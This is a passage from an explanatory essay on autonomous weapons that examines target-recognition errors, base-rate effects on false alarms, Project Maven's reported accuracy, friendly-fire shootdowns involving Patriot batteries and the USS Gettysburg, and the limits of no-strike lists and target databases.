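Calibration and accuracy both depend on the weapon operating in conditions like those in its training images. Engineers call a difference in conditions distribution shift, and it may involve the weather, the ground, the camera, the viewing angle or the objects themselves. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a war. A classifier trained on the old uniforms then performs worse, even though the classifier itself has not changed.

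The best-known military example is a 2021 US Air Force test, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" and its confidence at 90%. He attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

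The 65-percentage-point gap is alarming because a rule such as "attack only above 85% confidence" would have let most of the errors through. But Simpson was speaking from memory about an experimental program, and Defense One did not report how many images the test used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy.

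Ordinary testing can easily miss this problem. As Colijn and Podar describe, programmers commonly split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. If the collection comes from one week of flights, both sets show the same weather, come from the same camera and may even include the same trucks. A better test uses images from whole regions, seasons or sensors that were left out of training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a developer who trains a weapon on many kinds of terrain but keeps adjusting it to do well in European trials can make it worse in the tropics, even though the training set included tropical images.

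Militaries also have less data than car companies. As Defense One points out, a car company can photograph pedestrians from every angle and in any weather, but nobody can do that with Chinese or Russian missiles.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a well-tested classifier can be wrong about most of the targets it reports. Suppose a weapon searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military, a base rate of 2%. Its classifier flags 90% of the military vehicles as targets, but also 5% of the civilian ones.

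It therefore flags 18 of the 20 military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones. Of the 67 flagged vehicles, only 18 are military, or 27%. The other 49 are false positives. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d is the share of real targets that the classifier detects, and f is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags.

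When targets are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of the danger to civilians. The classifier labels 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 980 of them.

Looking at each flagged vehicle again can catch mistakes, but it helps less if the second look tends to repeat them.

| Second look at the 67 flagged vehicles | Military, still flagged | Civilian, still flagged | Share that are military |
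|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Half of the 49 civilian vehicles are look-alikes that always get flagged | 16.2 | 25.7 | 39% |
| Every answer is the same as before | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Two pictures taken a second apart by the same camera will probably share most errors, since a tarpaulin that makes a truck look like a launcher is there in both. A different sensor or angle is more likely to help, but many errors may remain, for example if a civilian truck has the same chassis as the military one and looks the same to every sensor.

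The base rate also affects calibration. Developers often train on sets with a much higher share of targets than the weapon will encounter, so that the network has enough examples to learn from. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a set in which half of the vehicles are military. At 90% confidence, the odds that a vehicle is military are 9 to 1. If only 2% of the vehicles the weapon encounters are military and nothing else has changed, the real odds are 9 × (2/98), or about 0.18 to 1. The vehicle then has about a 16% chance of being military, although the record still shows 90%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in a war they usually have to guess it.

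If 2% of the vehicles were military, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in a thousand for 95% of its flags to be right while still finding 90% of the targets. If half of the vehicles were military, the original 5% error rate would be enough. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson recounts an argument from American officials that relies on this arithmetic. They told her that recognition errors that would be unacceptable in a city may be acceptable in a declared war zone at sea, from which merchant ships have had time to leave. The argument is sound if the merchant ships really have left, which the classifier can't establish by itself.

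### Project Maven's record

Many of the public accuracy figures for military image recognition come from Project Maven. It is a decision-support system, so an analyst sees its errors before anyone fires. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* covers the first weeks of use. Other early figures come from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and Manson gave some later figures to The Wire China. The comparison with human analysts appeared in press reports in 2024.

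| Where and when | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017, after a week of trials | about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building |
| New terrain and uncertain conditions, first models | below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 10 to 30% at first, higher after retraining |
| Comparison reported in 2024 | about 60%, against 84% for US Army analysts; below 30% in bad conditions |

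The figures probably measure different things, since the objects and tests varied, but distribution shift would produce this pattern. Maven was trained on desert footage and, as Manson told The Wire China, failed in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine it could not recognise tanks or objects in snow. It also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so it was no use for checking whether a strike had worked.

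The failure in Ukraine was temporary. The Americans moved satellites, collected pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had the software companies retrain the programs, sometimes overnight. Scores then rose, though Manson gives no final figure. This is good evidence that developers can correct for distribution shift once they know about it and have new images. If an autonomous weapon were used on the first day of a war, its developers would not yet know about the shift or have new images, and no analyst would be there to notice that the labels were wrong.

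None of these reports states how often Maven flagged something that wasn't there, which matters more than the gap between 60% and 84%. In the example of 1,000 vehicles with a 5% false-flag rate, raising detection from 60% to 84% only increases the share of correct flags from 20% to 26%. Keeping detection at 60% and cutting the false-flag rate to 1% increases that share to 55%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

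Civilian and military researchers have since measured the effect of new surroundings more carefully. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) comes from TNO, a Dutch research institute that also does defence work. The researchers trained vehicle detectors on thermal images from three drone collections and tested them on two collections not used in training. They scored the results by mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds vehicles, outlines them and ranks them above false alarms. The score runs from 0 to 100, but it is not the percentage of vehicles found.

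| Test collection | Trained on the three original collections | With artificial thermal images added |
|---|---|---|
| Similar viewpoint to the training images | 50.8 | 60.1 |
| Flown at 5 to 20 metres, much lower than most of the training flights | 25.6 | 38.4 |

A generative model made the artificial images by converting ordinary colour photographs from the new collections into thermal ones. The conversion is partly guesswork, because a colour photograph doesn't show whether an engine is warm. Training on the artificial images still improved the detectors substantially, and varying those images raised scores on the low-altitude collection by as much as 3.3 points. Detectors trained on real thermal images from the new setting performed better still.

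The task was also easier than a weapon's, because the detectors had to find vehicles of any kind and did not have to distinguish army trucks from civilian ones. The method needs colour photographs of the new setting, which an attacker may not have for an area it has never flown over.

Fang and colleagues, who include researchers at a US Army laboratory, found a similar problem when the region changed. They collected aerial pictures from New Zealand and Utah and trained detectors on pictures of one area for use in another. Adding artificial pictures of the new area improved detection scores by 4 to 23% over training on the original area alone. Someone still has to mark which real pictures of the new area contain a vehicle, but not where the vehicle is, which saves a lot of labelling.

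Researchers still can't say precisely which changes reduce accuracy the most. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that even modern detectors lose accuracy in new regions, and that the test collections make the causes hard to separate. If all the pictures from one country were taken in the same period, for example, nobody can tell whether a poor score comes from the place or the date.

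Bad weather has received even less attention. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of software that finds missing people in drone images, notes that earlier tests in this field used clear conditions, apart from one supplement with artificial fog, snow, ice and blur. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that datasets for detecting drones from the ground also contain only clear air, even in their night scenes. A high score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works in fog.

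There is little public evidence about autonomous weapons themselves. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the United States was developing. Developers had adapted Maven's software to run aboard them and trained it on pictures of Chinese ships. In a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025, it sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking. Late deliveries and companies' preference for their own software caused some of the trouble, so the failure doesn't prove that the recognition problem is too hard to solve.

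Drones with some ability to recognize objects are already being used in Ukraine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Russian Lancet, which reportedly uses AI for targeting and has been widely used there. Investigators can't calculate an error rate from reports of use and videos of successful hits. They would also need records of the flights on which the software picked the wrong object or found nothing, and armies have little reason to publish those.

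### The strikes in Somalia

Even good accuracy figures would not show whether recognition software increases or reduces civilian deaths, since that also depends on how people use it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, examines American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017. Manson reports that Maven arrived that month at the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Bot Mutiny gives the counts from the version of the analysis that The Intercept published.

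| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The threefold rise in deaths came mostly from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is uncertain because it compares about 9 strikes with a little over 30. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four or five.

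Maven could still have led to more strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

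The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can compare those strikes with the rest. Shabibi acknowledges this and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. They also concern strikes that people decided on, so they can't show what an autonomous weapon would have done.

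Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the country should have been one of its more familiar settings. Maven's poor scores in new terrain therefore don't explain the Somali deaths either.

### Are people any better?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that software should be compared with real soldiers, who get tired, frightened and bored. On the Vincennes, for example, the computer had the airliner's altitude right when some of the crew had it wrong. Before Maven, as Manson described, five people might watch drone video all day and still miss a lot. In Afghanistan, Maven began to detect people in the video whom human screeners had not seen.

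In an American bombing exercise in October 2021 that used satellite images, AI reportedly cut the time between identifying a target and choosing a response to one hour, from as much as five. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the Army unit's work on AI targeting, also reported better accuracy, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* gives no accuracy figures. The programme's own users ran the exercise, so it is weak evidence about accuracy, though probably reliable about speed.

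Human soldiers can pass a US Army identification test while getting 12 of 40 combat vehicles wrong, even though they aren't under fire. The test, reproduced by Army Study Guide, an unofficial training site, has a pass mark of 28 correct answers, or 70%. The average soldier may do better than that, and naming the exact model is harder than telling a tank from a tractor.

In the only direct comparison among these figures, reported in 2024, analysts scored 84% and the software 60%. That result is now old for such a fast-moving field, and Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers had lacked a human baseline and found it hard to say who was better. They also considered the comparison unfair, because the software could search far more ground than any person and pass what it found to a human for checking. This is a good argument for decision-support systems but a much weaker one for autonomous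 weapons, which attack without that check.

A raid in Syria in October 2019 shows that a system can find more objects without identifying them better. American forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle carried three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then made the fatal mistake about who was in it. An autonomous weapon with the same detector would have needed some other way to determine who was inside.

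Two tired soldiers may misjudge different trucks, and one can correct the other, but a thousand drones with the same classifier will tend to misjudge the same truck in the same way. Agreement among the drones therefore adds little more than the repeated second look in the table above. If someone notices the error, however, developers can retrain one copy of the classifier and send the correction to every drone.

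## How does it tell friendly forces from enemy forces?

A classifier can correctly label a tank as a T-72 without identifying which side it belongs to, since Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s. Flags and painted markings help at close range, but mud can cover them, an enemy can copy them, and most radars can't detect them. The 0.90 for "hostile" in track 0417 is based only on the area where the launcher was driving.

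A closer look doesn't always identify a target correctly. In April 1994, two US Air Force pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after mistaking them for Mi-24 Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. According to NDU Press (2023), the crew of a radar aircraft monitoring the area also failed to identify the helicopters, partly because the helicopters' IFF had failed. People made these mistakes, but an autonomous weapon can also confuse similar shapes in its camera images.

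An autonomous weapon system usually has to rely on friendly forces to identify themselves. They can answer a coded radio signal, broadcast their positions, follow an agreed route or carry a tracker. Enemy forces don't report themselves, and most civilians have no way to. A "hostile" label is therefore mostly an inference from the lack of a friendly report and from the object's location and behavior.

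### Question and answer

In an IFF exchange, a ship, aircraft or ground battery sends a coded radio question, and a device on the other aircraft, the transponder, sends back a coded reply. The questioner's computer uses the reply's direction and timing to locate the sender, then matches the reply to a radar track. This matching is data association again, and it can go wrong in the same way, as it probably did when an operator on the Vincennes attached another aircraft's code to the airliner.

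IFF has five modes, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). All coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003 used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. Mode 4 is encrypted, so only a transponder with the current secret key can answer correctly. A Mode 4 reply is strong evidence of a friend if the computer matches it to the right track. Airliners can't answer in Mode 4 and reply instead in a civilian mode, which doesn't prove allegiance.

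A missing reply is much harder to interpret. The aircraft may be an enemy or an airliner. It may also be a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken or has an expired key, or whose pilot switched the transponder off to hide from enemy receivers. The weapon's own equipment may also be faulty.

The base-rate formula for classifiers also applies to silence. Let F be the number of friendly aircraft for each enemy object, and q the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply. If enemies never reply, the formula simplifies to

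chance that a silent object is an enemy = 1 / (1 + F × q)

In the 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and its Patriot air-defence batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, if 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply to an identification query, there are 40 such aircraft for every enemy missile, and an object that doesn't reply has only about a 2% chance of being an enemy. For that chance to reach 95%, friendly aircraft could fail to reply on no more than about one flight in 76,000.

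A sensible designer would also have the computer check whether the object flies like a missile. Suppose that one silent friend in 1,000 does. Then 96% of the silent objects that fly like missiles really are missiles. Even so, the expected number of silent friends that fly like missiles over 41,000 flights is 41,000 × 1% × 0.1%, or 0.41, which gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one during the war. The real risk was probably higher than in this invented example, because many batteries could observe the same flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could lead to a shootdown.

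### Shared positions, agreed routes and trackers

Friendly forces can also identify themselves without being asked. American and allied ships, aircraft and batteries exchange tracks and orders over a radio network called Link 16. Each aircraft on the network regularly broadcasts its identity and its own estimate of its position. A ship's computer can match this broadcast to a radar track and label the track friendly.

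The match is reliable only if the report is recent. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 3 km in 12 seconds. The computer can move the reported position forward, but if the pilot has turned since the report, the jet may be outside the gate. The computer then leaves both the report and the jet's radar track unmatched. A failed data link cuts off every friendly report sent through it, whereas a broken transponder affects only one aircraft.

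Flight corridors help air-defence crews identify friendly aircraft without radio. Planners give returning aircraft a route, a height and a speed, and crews treat any aircraft that keeps to them as probably friendly. But every battery's crew must know the route, a damaged aircraft may not be able to follow it, and an enemy who learns it can fly it too. Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, described the "airborne highways" over Iraq in his last email home (UPI, 2003). More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over the country every day, and one of White's main worries was avoiding American Patriot missiles.

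Few ground vehicles carry IFF transponders. Some carry trackers that use satellite navigation to find their position and send it to a headquarters, which can share a map of friendly units. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army was speeding up work on one such system, Blue Force Tracking, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second may be 3 km from its position on the map if its last report is five minutes old. A vehicle's tracker also doesn't cover soldiers who have climbed out and walked ahead, or an allied unit whose equipment uses a different network.

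A small loitering munition may have none of this information. An IFF query is a radio transmission, which can reveal the weapon's position, and an army may not want its secret keys aboard something that could land intact behind enemy lines. Planners may instead draw a boundary and assume that every vehicle of the listed type beyond it is hostile. If a friendly unit with similar vehicles crosses that boundary, the weapon may attack it.

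### The Tornado

The Patriot fires missiles from truck-drawn launchers at incoming missiles and aircraft. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with long experience working on the system for the US Army, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

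On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

The computer used a written rule that combined flight path with other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The rule's limits were very broad because the programmers had set them to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The Tornado fell within those limits when it began its descent. British investigators thought the limits should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

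Several other safeguards could have prevented the shot:

| Safeguard | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's transponder | had a fault, most likely a loss of power, with no warning in the cockpit |
| Mode 4 question | the battery's equipment worked, but no reply came |
| Mode 1 question | the battery had not loaded the codes |
| Link to headquarters | the battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery |
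| Return route | the Tornado kept to the published height and speed, but planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions |
| The crew's judgement | they had about a minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system |

The transponder passed a test before the engines started, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any IFF signal during the flight. It is hard to say how much the missing Mode 1 codes mattered, because if the transponder had no power, it could not have responded in any mode. The investigators still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, along with the poor communications. They thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

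The investigators described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile, as the rules of engagement allowed. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

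The British inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew acted on the error in the world model before the computer could correct it.

The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by radio after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. A procedure for returning without IFF already existed, but the Tornado's crew could not use it because they didn't know their IFF had failed.

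### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, American commanders wanted batteries to check each target again before firing. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left their computers in automatic mode, so the system could fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 from central Iraq back to an aircraft carrier. The two accounts of what happened don't fully agree.

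In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor's seeker switched on, it found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

According to CENTCOM's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a U.S. missile battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which recorded it as one. A second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming towards it. Each report made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary doesn't explain how the operators mistook a jet for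 a much faster missile.

According to Hawley, nobody decided to attack and the software fired on a false track, but according to CENTCOM's summary, a person gave the order. Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries, some of them classified, and his account explains how the second look failed. The order to bring launchers to ready may be the one described in the summary as an order to launch, but the origin of the track would still be in dispute. In either account, the batteries' agreement was weak evidence because the same interference or classification rule could have misled both.

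Neither account mentions the jet's IFF. Theodore Postol, a physicist and critic of the Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". His argument was sensible, but a rule against firing at aeroplanes would not have saved either jet, because the computers had labelled both as missiles.

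The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft shared much less information than people usually assumed. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection to its own headquarters. Its operation was "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which friends outnumbered enemies 4,000 to one.

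The board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors, sharing tracks better and giving operators more control over firing. Government Executive reported that an Army briefing also called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft, which would give controllers another check on whether a silent aircraft was friendly.

The board judged that the Patriot did its main job well, successfully engaging eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but crews' training didn't reflect this.

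After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so by Hawley's account the order effectively removed the Patriot from the war. Luckily, no more Iraqi missiles came. Requiring approval for every shot protects friendly aircraft, but it can leave the people the battery is defending exposed to attack.

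### USS Gettysburg

The USS Gettysburg had far more sources of information than the isolated battery in Kuwait. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser was in the Red Sea with the carrier Harry S. Truman, whose aircraft had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. The Gettysburg's crew then mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The crew of one jet ejected just before the missile hit. A missile missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths, according to its pilot.

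The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detailed account of the equipment. Besides the stale and mismatched IFF replies already mentioned, the ship's display sometimes did not show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. The mismatches involved tracks in the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that merges radar data from several ships and aircraft. An aircraft could therefore reply correctly and still have no friendly label on its shared track.

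Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. Marine Corps Times describes an outage of about three hours that evening, which ended more than two hours before the shots. Restoring the link evidently didn't solve everything, because the investigators also listed a problem with the friendly position reports sent over it.

Radar coverage was also poor. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and that an E-2D radar aircraft had a radar fault. The cruiser restored full coverage only shortly before firing, so it may have had little time to follow the returning jets.

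Around the same time, a new watch took over in the ship's combat information centre. The operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The F/A-18s appeared on their screens as unknown, even though other data should have indicated that they were friendly. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Expecting Houthi missiles, they concluded that the unknown objects were missiles.

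Some of the strike group's displays seem to have shown better information. Marine Corps Times reports that an officer on the group's staff noticed friendly "blue tracks" on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible and judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) also quotes them as finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the attack on the second jet. The cruiser and the carrier group had trained together very little. They had spent only seven of the previous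 45 days together, and a planned ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two days.

Public accounts differ over how much the equipment mattered. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only training, teamwork and the failure of crew members to challenge a wrong decision. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but also describes the IFF and radar malfunctions. Navy officers told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF software problem was "across the board", affecting other ships as well as cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The evidence fits a combination of causes, in which faulty equipment failed to label the jets as friendly and people then labelled them incorrectly.

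Less is known about the most recent cases. Three American F-15Es crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), while Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that a Kuwaiti jet was the main suspect. The investigation's findings do not appear to be public. In September, Valduga (2026) could cite only congressional data that listed the losses as friendly fire, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a CENTCOM statement in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

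### The same errors without a crew

An autonomous weapon with the same world model would not have behaved the same way in every case.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18s near the Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the machine's model | anti-radiation missile | ballistic missile | unknown |
| What people added | accepted the label and fired | readied the launchers (Hawley) or ordered a launch (CENTCOM) | decided that the jets were missiles |
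| Autonomous weapon with the same model | would probably have fired | would probably have fired, and may have done | depends on its rule for unknown objects |

An autonomous system might have avoided the mistake in the Tornado case. Human crews need time to react, which is one reason to fire early. A computer can react in a fraction of a second, so designers could have it keep observing for most of the available minute. By then it would probably have reclassified the Tornado. But a computer instructed to engage early, as the crew was, would have made the same mistake, perhaps sooner.

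In the Gettysburg case, the result would have depended on what an autonomous weapon was allowed to attack. A weapon that fires only at objects its own classifier has labelled as missiles would not have fired at either jet. One that treats every unknown object approaching the ship as hostile would have fired at both, and perhaps at a third friendly aircraft that the Gettysburg tracked but did not attack.

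A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots who get no friendly reply should next try to identify the aircraft by sight, and that a silent transponder alone doesn't justify an attack. This is a good rule when there is time to follow it, but a ship may have less than a minute to stop a low-flying missile, often at night, and its crew could die if it waits for a visual identification.

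Designers could at least have the computer check whether a missing transponder reply is informative. If five friendly aircraft are known to be nearby, and each has an independent 1% chance of a transponder failure, the chance that all five transponders fail together is one in ten billion. If none of the five replies, the fault is almost certainly in the weapon's own equipment or the radio conditions, and the computer should stop counting silence as evidence of an enemy. This check might have alerted the Gettysburg's new watch to the IFF problem, but it would not have helped the Tornado, because only one transponder had failed.

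## How does it know which places are protected?

Unlike a friendly jet, a hospital has no transponder to answer a coded radio query. From the air, hospitals and barracks are often both flat-roofed buildings with vehicles parked outside and people going in and out. They differ in what people do inside, which sensors mostly can't measure, so an autonomous weapon has to look the building up. The clinic near track 0417 is in the world model only because somebody put it on a list before launch.

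Markings are of limited help. At night, a red cross painted on a roof is about as warm as the paint around it, so a thermal imager may show a blank roof. Many schools and clinics have no markings. A playground or football pitch is a better clue, but the classifier needs training to recognise it, and an army barracks can also have a football pitch.

### How a place gets onto a list

Armed forces keep an official target database, which records the function and coordinates of places and objects that may be attacked. They also keep a no-strike list of places that must not be attacked, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Planners can turn either into zones on a map, including exclusion zones, where a weapon must not fire. A small loitering munition may store only the outlines of these zones, without the lists themselves.

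According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" entry. An analyst typically finds a facility in satellite pictures or other intelligence, records what it is for, and measures its coordinates. Analysts can then vet the target by checking whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. Commanders and lawyers separately decide whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the campaign.

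The legal check can't make up for a missing accuracy check. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a lawyer who reads "naval base" in the file will normally approve it as a target. It also says that American doctrine requires targeting officers to review all the available intelligence rather than simply accept an inherited label. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes formal vetting as optional.

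Staff at a regional command compile the no-strike list from intelligence databases and from coordinates sent by embassies, the United Nations and aid organisations. They have to keep reviewing the list, since a record doesn't change by itself when a warehouse becomes a clinic. Before a mission, planners copy the part of the list that covers the area and load it into the aircraft or weapon. If the master list is corrected later, that copy has to be updated separately.

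Small clerical mistakes can matter at any of these steps. If someone types a latitude of 36 degrees 43 minutes as 36.43 degrees, the site's recorded position will be off by 32 km, and the weapon will avoid the wrong place.

Once the list is aboard, the check itself is simple. A designer might have the weapon hold fire unless

D > R + 3 × √(t² + w² + m²)

Here D is the distance from the target to the nearest protected site, and R is the greatest distance at which the warhead can hurt people. The other letters are the standard deviations of the target's measured position, the weapon's own position and the site's mapped position. With R = 150 metres and errors of 8, 40 and 10 metres, the required distance is 150 + 3 × 42, or 276 metres. The clinic in track 0417 is 640 metres away, so the weapon may fire. The calculation works only if D is measured to the edge of the site. If the list records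 a large hospital as a single point at its main gate, the calculation would allow a strike on a ward 300 metres from the gate.

### What a missing entry means

The formula can't protect a clinic that isn't on the list. If a town has 40 protected sites and the list contains 38 of them, the weapon treats the other two as ordinary buildings. The model doesn't distinguish a building that someone checked and found no reason to protect from one that nobody checked.

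Designers can reverse the default, so that the weapon may attack only inside zones that people have examined and cleared, or only at sites in the target database. A missing entry can then cause the weapon to miss a target, but not to attack a clinic. This is safer, but the danger now comes from incorrect entries, because a school that someone has recorded as a naval base is a permitted target.

A no-strike list catches more of the errors in a target database when the two are built from different information. Suppose that 1% of the entries in the database are now civilian sites, and that the no-strike list omits 5% of such sites. If the two mistakes are independent, about one entry in 2,000 is a civilian site that the no-strike list omits. If analysts built both lists from the same old records, the figure could be close to one in 100.

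In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Just Security mentions the reported use of an outdated map. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases they used to check for protected sites still had the embassy at its former address. The database check therefore missed the planners' error.

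### MIDB and MARS

The main American target database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s. The Decoder reports that it still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it, so an analyst can record a discovery in one of them without changing the official target record. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

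The DIA is replacing MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which should automate much of the updating. The replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

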